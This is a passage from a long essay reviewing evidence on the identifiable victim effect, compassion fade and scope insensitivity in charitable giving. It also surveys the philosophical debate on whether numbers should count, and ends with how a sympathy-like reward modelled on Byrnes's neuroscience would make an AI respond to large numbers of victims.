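A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect and found a correlation of *r* = 0.05. Since *d* is about twice *r* for small effects, this equals a *d* of about 0.10. If gifts have a standard deviation of $8, as in the charity letters example, an identified victim would raise the average gift by 80 cents. A randomly chosen person who read about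 the identified victim would give more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time.

Even that estimate may be too high. Majumder and colleagues point out that the three studies in the set with the most statistical power found almost no effect, and one of them had 12,802 participants and an *r* of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the set to correct for publication bias and estimated *r* at 0.002, which would be worth about 3 cents in the same example. They also calculated that the data were about fifteen times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

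Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits several statistical models, some of which assume that the effect is exactly zero. It then averages the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data well. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a 2026 critique from Replication Index, objects that this can shrink a real effect twice. The starting assumptions can pull the estimate towards zero, and averaging it with the zero model then pulls it further. If the zero model gets 90% of the weight and a model with *r* = 0.04 gets the other 10%, the average is 0.004, a value that neither model supports.

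This is a good reason not to treat 0.002 as a precise measurement. But the very large studies in the set had results close to zero even before the correction. Anyone who rejects the method still has to explain why an effect that looked substantial with forty people per group nearly disappeared with thousands.

One possible explanation is that the effect is real for some people and reversed for others, so an average across both groups could be close to zero. In three studies, *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* tested whether thinking concretely or abstractly makes people more helpful. Two of the studies suggest that the identifiable victim effect occurs only in people who think morality requires partiality, and that it reverses in people who value impartiality. The idea is plausible, but researchers can explain almost any failed replication by dividing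 the sample afterwards, so it needs a large preregistered test.

The evidence for compassion fade looks stronger in the pooled data. In *Helping one or helping many?*, Butts and colleagues (2019) combined 95 samples with 13,259 people in total. They found that people said they would help larger groups of victims less, and also helped them less in practice. People also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and to have less impact, which partly explained the drop in help. Empathic concern did not fall significantly.

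If that is right, donors expect less satisfaction from helping and think they will achieve less as the number of victims grows, but their concern for the victims does not fade. That fits the large online experiment by Hagman and colleagues, in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

The pooled decline warrants caution, though. The samples averaged only 140 people, so the whole collection is barely larger than the biggest study in Lee and Feeley's set. The collection also predates the large replications by Moche, Majumder and their colleagues, and it leaves out experiments in which people compared groups of different sizes side by side, which often produce different results.

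### Money outside the laboratory

In September 2015, newspapers around the world published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned when his family tried to reach Greece. Ye and colleagues recount that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The war had already killed hundreds of thousands of people, but Slovic, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016), in *Iconic photographs and the ebb and flow of empathic response*, write that "the world was basically asleep" until the photographs appeared.

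The response was short-lived. When 700 refugees drowned the following May, there was much less news coverage. Slovic and colleagues argue that laws and institutions have to turn such moments into sustained help, because sympathy alone will not.

A 55-fold rise is far larger than anything in the experiments, but the two are not directly comparable, because nobody randomly assigned Swedes to see either the photograph or a death toll. The picture was news, reached people who had not been thinking about Syria, and appeared while the refugee crisis was already a major political issue in Europe. In an experiment, everyone reads the appeal in front of them. If a photograph works mainly by making people notice a cause, it could raise a lot of money in public and still have no effect in an experiment.

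The same photograph might therefore do little in a charity's ordinary letters. Lesner and Rasmussen tested this kind of appeal in real fundraising letters, some portraying an identifiable victim and others giving statistics. Hart and colleagues report that the two kinds of letter did equally well. For a charity deciding whether to rewrite its letters around one person, this is a better test than the Kurdi donations, because the charity was asking for real money and the donors had not signed up for a psychology experiment.

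Attention does seem to affect real giving in other ways. In Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026), *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving*, a large international charity in Germany wrote to 105,000 of its existing donors. Some letters included an appeal to give together with other donors in the neighbourhood. This was meant to encourage giving, but it made donors 33% less likely to sign an additional pledge. The researchers think the word "neighbourhood" made people think of needs close to home, which made a charity working abroad seem less compelling.

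They express the idea in a model of memory. A donor can't consider every possible beneficiary, so some come to mind and others don't, depending partly on what the donor has just read. The chance that the donor thinks of a given state of the world *ω*, such as one in which the greatest need is abroad, follows

*P*(*ω* comes to mind) ∝ *π*(*ω*) × *S*(*ω*, *C*)

where *π* is how likely that state really is, *C* is the cue, and *S* is how similar the two are. Suppose a donor would normally consider "the money is needed most abroad" and "the money is needed most at home" equally likely. If a mention of the neighbourhood makes the second thought three times as easy to recall, the donor will act as if the odds were 25% to 75%. The letter has told the donor nothing about need in either place.

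To test the mechanism, Henkel and colleagues ran online experiments with about 2,900 people in Britain, who divided £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. In one experiment, participants learned they would later answer a short survey about either homelessness or victims of war. Those expecting the survey about war gave 12% more to the international charity. They also mentioned people abroad more often when asked whom they would most like to help.

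The field experiment did not measure what donors were thinking, so the explanation for the 33% drop is partly inferred from the online results. A neighbourhood appeal might also reduce giving by letting people feel that others will give instead, but the researchers cite a related experiment in which telling donors about other donors, without mentioning the neighbourhood, increased giving. The drop had disappeared by the next fundraising rounds, which suggests a passing shift in attention. These findings do not concern the number of victims, but they show that a cue can redirect money when the needs have not changed.

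The largest set of donation data on the effect of numbers comes from GoFundMe, a website where people raise money for personal and charitable causes. In *Compassion for all*, Meier (2023) used image-recognition software to count the people in the main picture of each of 64,024 fundraising projects in four countries. He compared projects in the same category and, in most analyses, adjusted for what their descriptions said. None of his 256 versions of the analysis showed that projects picturing more people raised significantly less. Among projects picturing at most twelve people, most versions showed that projects raised about $25 more for each extra person.

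Meier concludes that these donations contradict compassion fade, and they are evidence against the idea that showing a second or third person discourages donors. But the average project raised $4,390, so an extra $25 per person is a gain of less than 1%, and showing eight people instead of one would add about 4%. That is closer to no increase than to any sensible response to eight times the need.

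The number of people in a picture also doesn't reliably show how many people a gift will help. A fundraiser that pictures a sick child with her parents and brothers is still raising money for one child. It may raise more because a large, close family has more friends to ask. Meier's statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

GoFundMe also displays many projects together, which brings the data closer to joint evaluation. Meier therefore expected larger groups to do better, and cites experiments by Garinther and colleagues (2022) in which people gave more to larger groups when they saw several appeals, either together or one after another. He also describes a study by Hsee and colleagues in which people offered twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 when they saw both options, but the same amount for either number when they saw only one.

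A much larger set of data on side-by-side choices comes from *My Goodness*, an online game in which about 257,000 people chose between pairs of donations. On average, players preferred helping three strangers to keeping the money, and helping six strangers to helping a relative. The identifiable victim effect varied by scenario and often reversed. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, warns against treating these results as representative of humanity. The players chose to take part, half of those who answered a survey were under 24, and many had come from a website about moral dilemmas. Nearly all of the choices were hypothetical, and a player could help more people at no extra cost by choosing the other charity. The game therefore shows that people can respond to numbers when they see them laid out, but not that they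 normally do.

Large disasters also seem to attract more money than small ones. In *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*, Zagefka (2021) gives the 2004 Asian tsunami as an example and argues that donors respond to how much human suffering they perceive. Bigger disasters also get more news coverage, so we can't tell from the totals how sensitive any one donor is to the death toll. Still, the totals are hard to reconcile with compassion fade.

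### How well each effect holds up

The use of hypothetical money may explain part of one failed replication, but it does not explain the overall conflict between the old experiments and the new ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman asked about hypothetical gifts, whereas the original Rokia experiment used real cash, and people may be less moved by a single victim when they have nothing to give up. But the experiment that Majumder and colleagues failed to reproduce also used hypothetical gifts. When Västfjäll and colleagues switched from hypothetical gifts to real coins, the advantage of one child over two shrank. Lesner and Rasmussen asked for real donations and found no difference.

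The identifiable victim effect on giving is therefore very weak on average, with a *d* of at most 0.1 in ordinary appeals and possibly zero. People do often feel more for an identified person. A single victim can also attract enormous donations when a photograph becomes news, though in the Kurdi case the effect of identification can't be separated from that of publicity.

The singularity effect has even less support. The close repeat with 1,835 people found no trace of the striking original pattern, and the experiment by Hart and colleagues found no advantage for one named mother over five. Kogut and Ritov did find the effect several times, including with real money, so it may exist under conditions that nobody has yet identified, but it would be unwise to assume it in a new setting.

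Compassion fade appears on average in pooled studies, and gifts may well fall slightly as the number of people in need rises when donors see one appeal at a time. But it is not a general law, since in the largest tests gifts stayed level or compassion rose with the number of children. People who compare groups usually favour the larger one.

The evidence for psychophysical numbing is unsettled. Three attempts to repeat one of the classic demonstrations found the opposite effect, so the safest reading is that the number of people at risk can push judgements in either direction. The original effect was much stronger when students learned what percentage of a camp's need the aid would meet. A preference for high percentages may be a more reliable effect than the dulling of feeling by large numbers.

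Scope insensitivity has the best support. Maier and colleagues suggest that there is better evidence that giving stays flat as the number in need rises than that people give extra to one person, and Majumder and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. Their participants could help save eight children for the price of one and offered no more for the eight. The polar bear results fit this interpretation, as do the earlier studies of birds and human lives. Results from Moche and colleagues also suggest that people don't decide how much to give by thinking about the size of the group. People offered $47 on average for the 20 kindergarten children, but $90 if they first had to say what they would give to one child.

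But not every flat result supports the suggestion. In the Rokia comparison and in Hart and colleagues' version of it, only the number in need changed, so a donor who offered the same amount made no mistake. Many of the experiments that varied the number a gift would help used hypothetical gifts or allowed only small ones. The flatness also depends on people seeing one option at a time, as the polar bear results show.

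The evidence for the broader salience distortion is stronger than the evidence for the effect of a single named victim. Donors gave less to children with the same illness from another country, and a passing mention of a neighbourhood or a survey changed which causes they supported. What comes to mind and how close it feels seem to influence giving more reliably than whether the appeal shows one person or eight.

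## Should concern grow in step with numbers?

Somebody who offers the same sum to save eight children as to save one has made a mistake only if saving eight matters more. Most people and most philosophers think it obviously does. But they disagree about why, and their reasons lead to different answers when the harms are unequal. Anyone who wants to correct the human response, including a developer who doesn't want an AI system to inherit it, first has to say what a correct response would be.

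Two hypothetical choices separate the main views. In the first, someone owns just enough of a life-saving drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. In the second, the owner can either save David or spare a million people a mild headache lasting a day. All of these people are strangers to the owner.

### Counting everyone and adding up

The simplest standard is to count each person's good equally and choose the larger total. On this view the owner should save the five, because five deaths are five times as bad as one. Slovic adopts this straight-line standard in *If I look at the mass I will never act*.

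He writes about genocide. In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered about 800,000 people in 100 days, and during the killing the UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force there from 2,500 to 270. The force's commander believed that 5,500 extra troops, sent promptly, could have saved tens of thousands of lives. The case shows how much harm indifference to large numbers can do. It is weaker evidence that concern should grow in exact proportion to the death toll, because even someone whose concern grew much more slowly would have had enough reason to send the troops.

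Adding up harms also implies that enough mild headaches would be worse than David's death, which is harder to accept. Suppose David would otherwise live another 50 years, or about 18,000 days, and a mild headache takes away a tenth of a day's value. His death is then as bad as about 180,000 headaches, and a million headaches are worse than five deaths. Other figures would change the number of headaches needed, but there would always be such a number. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, points out that theories that give extra weight to the badly off, or that also value equality, usually just raise it.

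### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that the owner has any duty to save the five. He would flip a coin, which gives all six people an even chance, and would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. Someone might tell David to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, and David could answer, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him than the deaths of the five. Taurek thinks David would do nothing wrong by saving himself, and neither would a friend who owned the drug and used it to save him. But if there were a duty to prevent the five deaths, friendship would be a weak excuse for ignoring it, so Taurek concludes that no such duty exists.

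Taurek reaches this conclusion because he values people differently from objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because together the five are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and none of the five people would lose more than David would. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't give anyone a migraine. He would therefore compare David's death with a single headache, and presumably save David however many other people had headaches.

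Taurek argues from empathy. He says that he can empathise with each of the six people in his example, but that no seventh person suffers the total of their suffering. Slovic treats it as a defect in human psychology that people can't feel a hundred deaths a hundred times as strongly as one, but for Taurek there is no such total to feel.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. Most people believe they may give some priority to themselves and those they love. It doesn't follow that a stranger, who loses nothing either way, may give David the same priority.

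Parfit also defended the idea that suffering can be totalled across people. A person who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than a person who has one, and Taurek does not deny this. If fifty people have one headache each, there is again more suffering, in the same sense of "more". Nobody feels all fifty, but the person with fifty headaches never feels them all at once either. If a sum of pain had to be felt by one person, it would be natural to require that it also be felt at one moment, and then even one person's pains would not add up.

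Taurek's remaining argument is that flipping a coin shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He conceded that there is some reason to give David a chance, but thought the extra lives outweigh it.

Another objection, which *Don't Count on Taurek* makes, is that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. He would flip a coin between saving David and saving five other people, and also between saving David and saving those five plus a sixth. Yet surely nobody would flip a coin between saving the five and saving all six. Taurek acknowledged in a footnote that it was not obvious how he should handle overlapping groups, and left them aside. He could reply that he isn't ranking outcomes, but he would then need some other explanation of why the sixth person should be saved.

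Even Taurek lets numbers guide some public decisions. He imagines a coast guard captain who can evacuate either the many people at the north end of a volcanic island or the few at the south end. If the islanders bought the ship together without knowing where they would be, each would have reason to agree in advance that it should go to the larger group. With five people in the north and one in the south, that policy gives each of them a five in six chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives each a one in two chance. The captain can go north without claiming that five deaths are worse than one. But the argument fails if the southerners already know where they live when the agreement is made.

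### Comparing claims one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known attempt to avoid adding people up without ending in a coin toss. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object, each on their own behalf, so a million small complaints never combine into a large one. David's complaint against dying prevails because it is far stronger than anyone's complaint against a headache.

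In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching.

The case of the five deaths is harder, because each of the five has the same complaint as David. Scanlon breaks the tie without adding complaints together. When there is one person on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still flips a coin, that person can object that her life has made no difference to the decision. The rescuer should therefore save the larger group.

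Scanlon's argument assumes that adding something to one side of a tie will break it, but it doesn't always. Few people would let a cured sore throat decide which of two strangers lives. A second life matters much more than a sore throat, but someone who agrees with Taurek can still say that the second person's life did count, since the coin flip gave her an even chance. Even if Scanlon's argument succeeds, it shows only that saving the five takes priority, not how much more important it is to save them.

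### Adding only claims of comparable strength

A strict ban on adding goes too far in the other direction. If David's claim beats every other claim taken singly, the owner should save him even if the alternative is to prevent a million people from becoming paraplegic. (Voorhoeve lists Scanlon among those who have defended some exception for harms that are nearly as serious.)

Voorhoeve proposes adding up claims, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim qualifies if the person who holds it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's strongest competing claim. A man may prevent his own paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, so his claim counts against a death, and enough such claims can outweigh it. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a death, even if a million people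 would have them. On this view, the owner should save the five rather than David, and David rather than the million.

Like Taurek, Voorhoeve puts himself in each person's place in turn, but he then counts the claims he can sympathise with.

In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, 64% thought some number of paraplegias could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% would save the life regardless of the number of paraplegias or headaches, and only 4% thought enough of either could outweigh the death. Voorhoeve warns that people with a special interest in the problem were probably over-represented.

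Numbing may partly explain these answers, since a billion headaches are no easier to picture than a thousand. It can't be the whole explanation, because most of the same people did base their choice on numbers when the harm was paraplegia. Even so, judgements about enormous numbers of tiny harms deserve less confidence than the judgement about David and the five.

Critics have also found that adding an option Voorhoeve would reject can, strangely, change his choice between the other two. Suppose that a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death, that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias, and that a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. Voorhoeve would save the fingers rather than prevent the paraplegias if those were the only options. If saving one person from death became a third option, the fingers would no longer count, and he would prevent the paraplegias and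 let that person die.

Voorhoeve replies with an example. You are allowed to keep a spare room empty rather than offer it to an asylum seeker. Then a friend to whom you once promised the room asks to stay. You may no longer keep it empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker, whose need is greater. The friend's request rules out one option even if you don't grant it. This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but it still means that no fixed list of values, with one figure for a lost finger and another for a death, could reproduce Voorhoeve's choices.

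### Known people and people known only as a risk

So far David has been certain to die without the drug. Now suppose that a million people with headaches can each take a pill that cures the headache but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. Many would take it, since people often accept small risks of death for minor conveniences. If all of them take it, about one will die. The choice is again between preventing one death and curing a million headaches, but now curing the headaches seems better.

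Contractualists disagree about such cases. If they judge the pill by how things turn out, the person who dies has a much stronger complaint than anyone with a headache, so the pill is unacceptable. That reasoning would also forbid vaccinating children against a serious but non-fatal disease if the vaccine had a remote chance of killing a child. Johann Frick therefore judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Everyone who wants the pill then has reason to accept the policy. Caspar Hare similarly argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* against theories that sometimes forbid what is best in expectation for everyone.

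But Frick's method also gives known victims a stronger claim. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, gives the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second cures a child completely 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise fails, so about a thousand children will die. If nobody can tell which children it will fail, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, and Frick would use it. If doctors already know that it will fail a thousand children with a particular gene, the expected number of deaths is the same, but each of those children can object to certain death, so Frick would use the first.

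Żuradzki objects that some cases fall in between, such as when a gene determines who will die but nobody has tested for it. Frick's answer then depends on whether the test is simple and cheap, so a laboratory's prices could change which vaccine is the right choice, and an official might have a motive not to find out who would die. Frick does allow a large enough difference in numbers to outweigh the claims of known victims.

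As Żuradzki presents it, Hare's argument in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) depends instead on whether there is any fact about who would have been saved. Suppose that Alice and one of her four friends will die, and a rescuer can prevent only one of these deaths. Helping Alice raises her chance of survival from zero to certainty. Helping the friends raises each one's chance from 75% to certainty. If nothing settles which friend would have died, helping Alice does something very good for one person, while helping the friends does something fairly good for four, and Hare thinks helping Alice is better. But the preference is slight, and he holds that the obligation to aid two merely statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person.

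Others say Alice should come first because she is in the most danger. Hare doubts that a chance of survival is a good to be shared out, since someone who dies is not much better off for having had a high chance. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, defends the view that raising someone's chance of survival matters more morally when that chance is low. He compares rescuing one trapped miner with a safety measure that would also save about one life, by cutting the risk of death for a hundred others by almost one percentage point each.

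To see how much difference this could make, suppose that the moral value of a chance is its square root. Raising the trapped miner's chance from zero to one is worth 1. Raising a hundred miners' chances from 98% to 99% is worth about 0.5 in total, so the trapped miner comes first. With two hundred miners, the safety measure would be slightly better. (The square root is only an illustration, and Stefánsson doesn't commit himself to a formula.)

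A newer argument concerns whether a victim exists at all. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing at a person with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers to destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the person in front of the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas there may be nobody in the box. Zameska concludes that a contractualist who must do one or the other should destroy the box, and uses this to defend favouring identified victims.

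These arguments do little to justify a donor's preference for a child with a photograph over equally hungry children without one, since those children are in as much danger and certainly exist. Nor do they justify ignoring a large group because its members are anonymous. If three million people do not have enough to eat, the harm is certain even when we cannot name anyone who suffers it. The arguments matter more when the groups face different risks, as in the choice between treating people who already have AIDS and preventing future infections. There they may justify saving somewhat fewer lives, though how many fewer is still disputed.

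### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued against using empathy as a moral guide in *Against Empathy* (2016). He uses the word to mean sharing another person's feelings, and he compares empathy to a spotlight because it is bright, narrow and easily pointed at whoever is attractive or near. In one example, a faulty vaccine makes a girl seriously ill, and people who feel for her want to stop the vaccine programme. Stopping it would cause a dozen other children to die, but nobody can feel for them in the same way because no one will ever know who they are. Bloom wants people to rely on reasoning and compassion instead.

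The large replications have weakened Bloom's argument about single victims, but his complaint that empathy is insensitive to numbers has held up better. That complaint counts against empathy only if numbers should matter morally, and Taurek, who also starts from empathy, denies that they should. Bloom therefore needs something like Parfit's argument that they do.

One reply comes from Slovic, who writes that "without affect, information lacks meaning", where affect is the feeling that something is good or bad. Someone who felt nothing about any death could understand that 800,000 people had been murdered without being moved to act. Reasoning that only removes a bias might also leave the victims worse off, as it seemed to when people learned of their inconsistency about Rokia.

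Bloom and Slovic disagree less than they seem to. Bloom wants to keep compassion, which is itself a feeling, and Slovic doesn't trust feeling to respond to mass murder without help from moral argument and international law. They can agree that people need some concern for individuals and some way of counting that doesn't depend on how strongly they feel. The remaining empirical question is whether concern without shared feeling is strong enough to make people act.

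### Four response curves

If each person faces the same harm, a curve plotting the importance of helping them against the number of people helped could take four simple shapes. The figures below take the importance of saving one person as 1 and, for the falling and levelling curves, reuse the earlier formulas with *b* = ½.

| Curve | Importance of saving 100 people | Views that reject it for equal, serious harms |
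|---|---:|---|
| Falling | 0.1 | All four views |
| Flat | 1 | Adding up, Scanlon, Voorhoeve |
| Levelling off | 10 | Adding up, Voorhoeve, Taurek |
| Proportional | 100 | Taurek |

The falling curve is wrong on any view that gives weight to additional lives, because the curve would make saving a hundred people less important than saving one of them. Taurek gives extra lives no weight, but he also sees no reason to prefer one stranger to many. He might still excuse a private donor who chose the one out of fondness, as he excuses the owner who saves a friend.

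The flat curve fits only Taurek's view, so almost everyone else must think it a mistake to care no more about saving eight children than about saving one. Scanlon is missing from the last two rows because he breaks ties in favor of larger groups without measuring the difference. Voorhoeve accepts the proportional curve for equal claims that are strong enough to count. Headaches are too weak to count against a death, so his curve for them stays at zero even when there are a million.

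None of these views supports psychophysical numbing, since the number at risk doesn't change what a rescue does for the people it saves.

The levelling curve is the disputed one, and its main problem is that it makes the value of a life depend on how we group people. Under the square-root rule, rescuing a hundred people from one sinking ship is worth 10. Rescuing a hundred people from a hundred separate boats is worth 100 if we count each rescue on its own, even though nothing about the passengers explains the difference.

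There are better reasons for actions to level off as numbers grow. When only one of two groups can be rescued, some philosophers would hold a lottery in which each group's chance is proportional to its size. Against a single person, a group of five would have an 83% chance of rescue and a group of a hundred about 99%. The chance levels off because it can't exceed 100%, even though everyone counts equally. If Parfit is right that people may give themselves some priority, a donor may keep some money for her own life however many people need it. There is also a practical worry that, if importance has no ceiling, a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of people could outweigh everything else. These are reasons to limit what people do or must give up in response to large numbers, but they don't show that the hundredth person's life matters less than the first person's.

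## How a reward triggered by beliefs would treat large numbers

Engineers who copied human sympathy into an AI would be choosing one of these curves, whether or not they meant to. Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed proposal for what they might copy. He asks what kind of brain circuit could make a person care about someone out of sight, partly because he expects somebody to build an AI that learns the way a brain does. His theory has consequences for how a sympathetic AI would respond to large numbers, though he did not design it to explain why people neglect them.

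### From seeing a person to thinking of one

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, striatum, amygdala and a few other areas learn during a person's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem follow mostly innate rules and issue the rewards.

A reader's knowledge of Amina consists of patterns in the learning part, and no gene can specify in advance which pattern will mean "Amina is hungry". Yet that pattern somehow has to affect the part that issues rewards.

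Fear of spiders illustrates Byrnes's solution. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for things like a skittering shape, and they set off alarm. Learned predictors elsewhere in the brain use what the person is thinking to predict that alarm. With experience, they predict it when the person only hears that a spider is behind them, and the brainstem reacts to the prediction as it would to a spider.

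The same arrangement would let a belief produce a reward. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, someone who saw one could shut her eyes and feel better, and she would soon learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* that a brain avoids this mistake if it generalises before it issues the reward, because believing that a spider is nearby is then punishing even when she can't see it.

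The innate detectors for people respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes thinks that they all switch on one signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species), and that learned predictors can switch it on when nobody is there. While the signal is on, the cortex stops attending to the body's own sensations for a fraction of a second, so any feeling it represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person. If the thought of Amina brings misery to mind, the innate part of the brain can treat the misery as hers.

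Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. His example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025) is watching a man get punched in the stomach. The thought overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, so it weakly activates the predictor for cringing. The simulation is involuntary and could lead to envy or gloating as easily as to kindness.

The reward also depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. A friend's misery brings a negative reward, and an enemy's brings a positive one. Arousal, the momentary jump in alertness when something seems important, multiplies the result. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings because more is at stake. He calls the reward that comes from a friend's pleasure or suffering *Sympathy Reward*.

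Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the account goes on. The table separates what he builds on from what he adds.

| Step | Neuroscience | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, responds innately to faces and movement | All such detectors feed one "thinking of a conspecific" signal, whose location is unknown |
| Extending this to beliefs | Brains learn to predict their own innate reactions | A prediction alone can switch the signal on |
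| Reading the other person's feeling | Thoughts about oneself and about others partly overlap | Attention briefly leaves one's own body, so that the feeling counts as the other person's |
| Issuing the reward | Circuits in the hypothalamus shape social behaviour in mice | Friendship sets the sign of the reward and arousal sets its size |

Adam Marblestone, who has long argued that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, assessed the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He calls it "far from validated in its details" but cites several findings that fit. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect complexity if those regions hold the innate rules. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song the bird remembers from its tutor. A brain can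 therefore compute a reward by comparing something with a memory, which makes belief-triggered reward plausible in general but doesn't show that human sympathy works this way. Byrnes still calls his account "a sketch" in the title of the version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) he posted in May.

### Could empathy arise by accident?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge argues that basic empathy needs no special circuit. No animal can experience every situation, so its brain has to learn a reward model, which predicts the animal's own reward in situations it has never met. The model works from the brain's internal description of the situation. "I am hungry" and "Amina is hungry" have similar descriptions, because a brain that kept separate concepts for itself and for others would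 need up to twice the storage and twice the data. The reward model therefore predicts something bad in both cases. The second prediction is strictly an error, but it works as a simple form of empathy.

Millidge expects empathy to be stronger toward creatures more like oneself, which fits people's preference for their own group and for animals closely related to us. He also cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food when doing so gives another rat a painful shock.

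His theory doesn't directly address numbers, but it seems to imply that they would have little effect. Most readers have been hungry, so Amina's state resembles one they know. But a reward model that generalises from one's own experience has nothing to generalise from when judging the size of a crowd, because nobody has experienced being 300,000 people.

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes objects that the accident would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to like feta until the first bite, and after that will judge the two separately. Similarly, eating tofu brings a reward and watching Ahmed eat tofu doesn't, so a brain that keeps learning will stop expecting a reward from watching him.

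Suppose the brain initially predicts a reward of 2 from watching Ahmed eat, but gets 0 and corrects a tenth of its error each time. The prediction falls to about 0.24 after 20 meals and about 0.01 after 50. The empathy can therefore last only if something keeps supplying real reward.

Millidge partly accepted this in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. He said that people do lose much of their empathy with experience, and that where it survives, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and issue an actual reward. That is close to Byrnes's theory, but they still disagree about why people lose empathy. Byrnes suspects that they learn to avoid the unpleasant reaction. Millidge thinks desensitisation is more likely, because people also grow used to others' joy, which they would want to seek out.

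Byrnes's objection seems right for any agent that keeps learning from its own rewards. It is weaker for an AI whose training stops early, because the error might remain. But a designer who wants lasting concern cannot rely on an error that further training tends to remove, and would have to supply a reward.

### A toy model

A toy model, made up for illustration and much simpler than Byrnes's circuit, shows what such a reward might do with numbers. The agent has one thought at a time. If the thought is about a friend or a friendly stranger in distress, the reward is

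*R* = −(*A* × *C* × *D*)

where *A* is arousal, from 0 to 1, *C* is how strongly the thought registers as being about a person, also from 0 to 1, and *D* is how distressed the agent believes that person to be, from 0 to 10. The figures below are invented.

| Thought | Arousal | Recognition | Believed distress | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Amina is hungry" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7 | −5.04 |
| "300,000 people are hungry" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7 | −0.42 |

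Thinking of Amina is twelve times as unpleasant for this agent as thinking of 300,000 people. If it expects a good meal to bring the reward back to zero, it gains 5.04 in reward by feeding her and 0.42 by feeding all 300,000.

If each of the 300,000 counted as much as Amina does, the total reward would be about −1.5 million, which is 3.6 million times the reward the agent gets from the thought of the group.

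The twelvefold gap comes from the invented figures, so it proves nothing. But the formula would leave out the number of people with any figures. The reward depends on a thought, and "300,000 people are hungry" is one thought, just as "Amina is hungry" is. If the two thoughts had equal arousal and recognition, both would bring a reward of −5.04. The agent would then be scope insensitive, but would show neither compassion fade nor a preference for a named child. Believed distress would not reflect the number of people either, because nobody in the crowd need be hungrier than Amina. Taurek would not consider this insensitivity to numbers a mistake.

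The agent could get nearer to the total by thinking of the 300,000 people one by one. At one second each, that would take a person about 83 hours without a break. An AI might do it in minutes, but it would be punished each time it thought of someone.

Vividness is a separate source of distortion and works through arousal and recognition. A reader of *Social drives 1* asked Byrnes why compassion does not grow with the number of victims when stage fright does seem to grow with the size of an audience. Byrnes replied that an earthquake in the news is abstract and several steps removed from the signals that train the circuit, whereas a speaker can make eye contact with one real person after another. He later described much of this reply as low-confidence brainstorming. On this explanation, a face in a photograph evokes more compassion than a numeral because it is closer to what the innate detectors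 respond to.

The advantage can disappear, though. Someone who runs a refugee camp may find news of 300,000 hungry people far more alarming than a photograph of one child. With arousal at 1 and recognition at 0.9, the thought of the crowd brings a reward of −6.3, which is worse than the thought of Amina. In the model, then, compassion can fade, stay level or rise with numbers, depending on what catches the agent's attention. Experiments on people have found all three, but this is weak evidence for the model because it could have accommodated almost any result.

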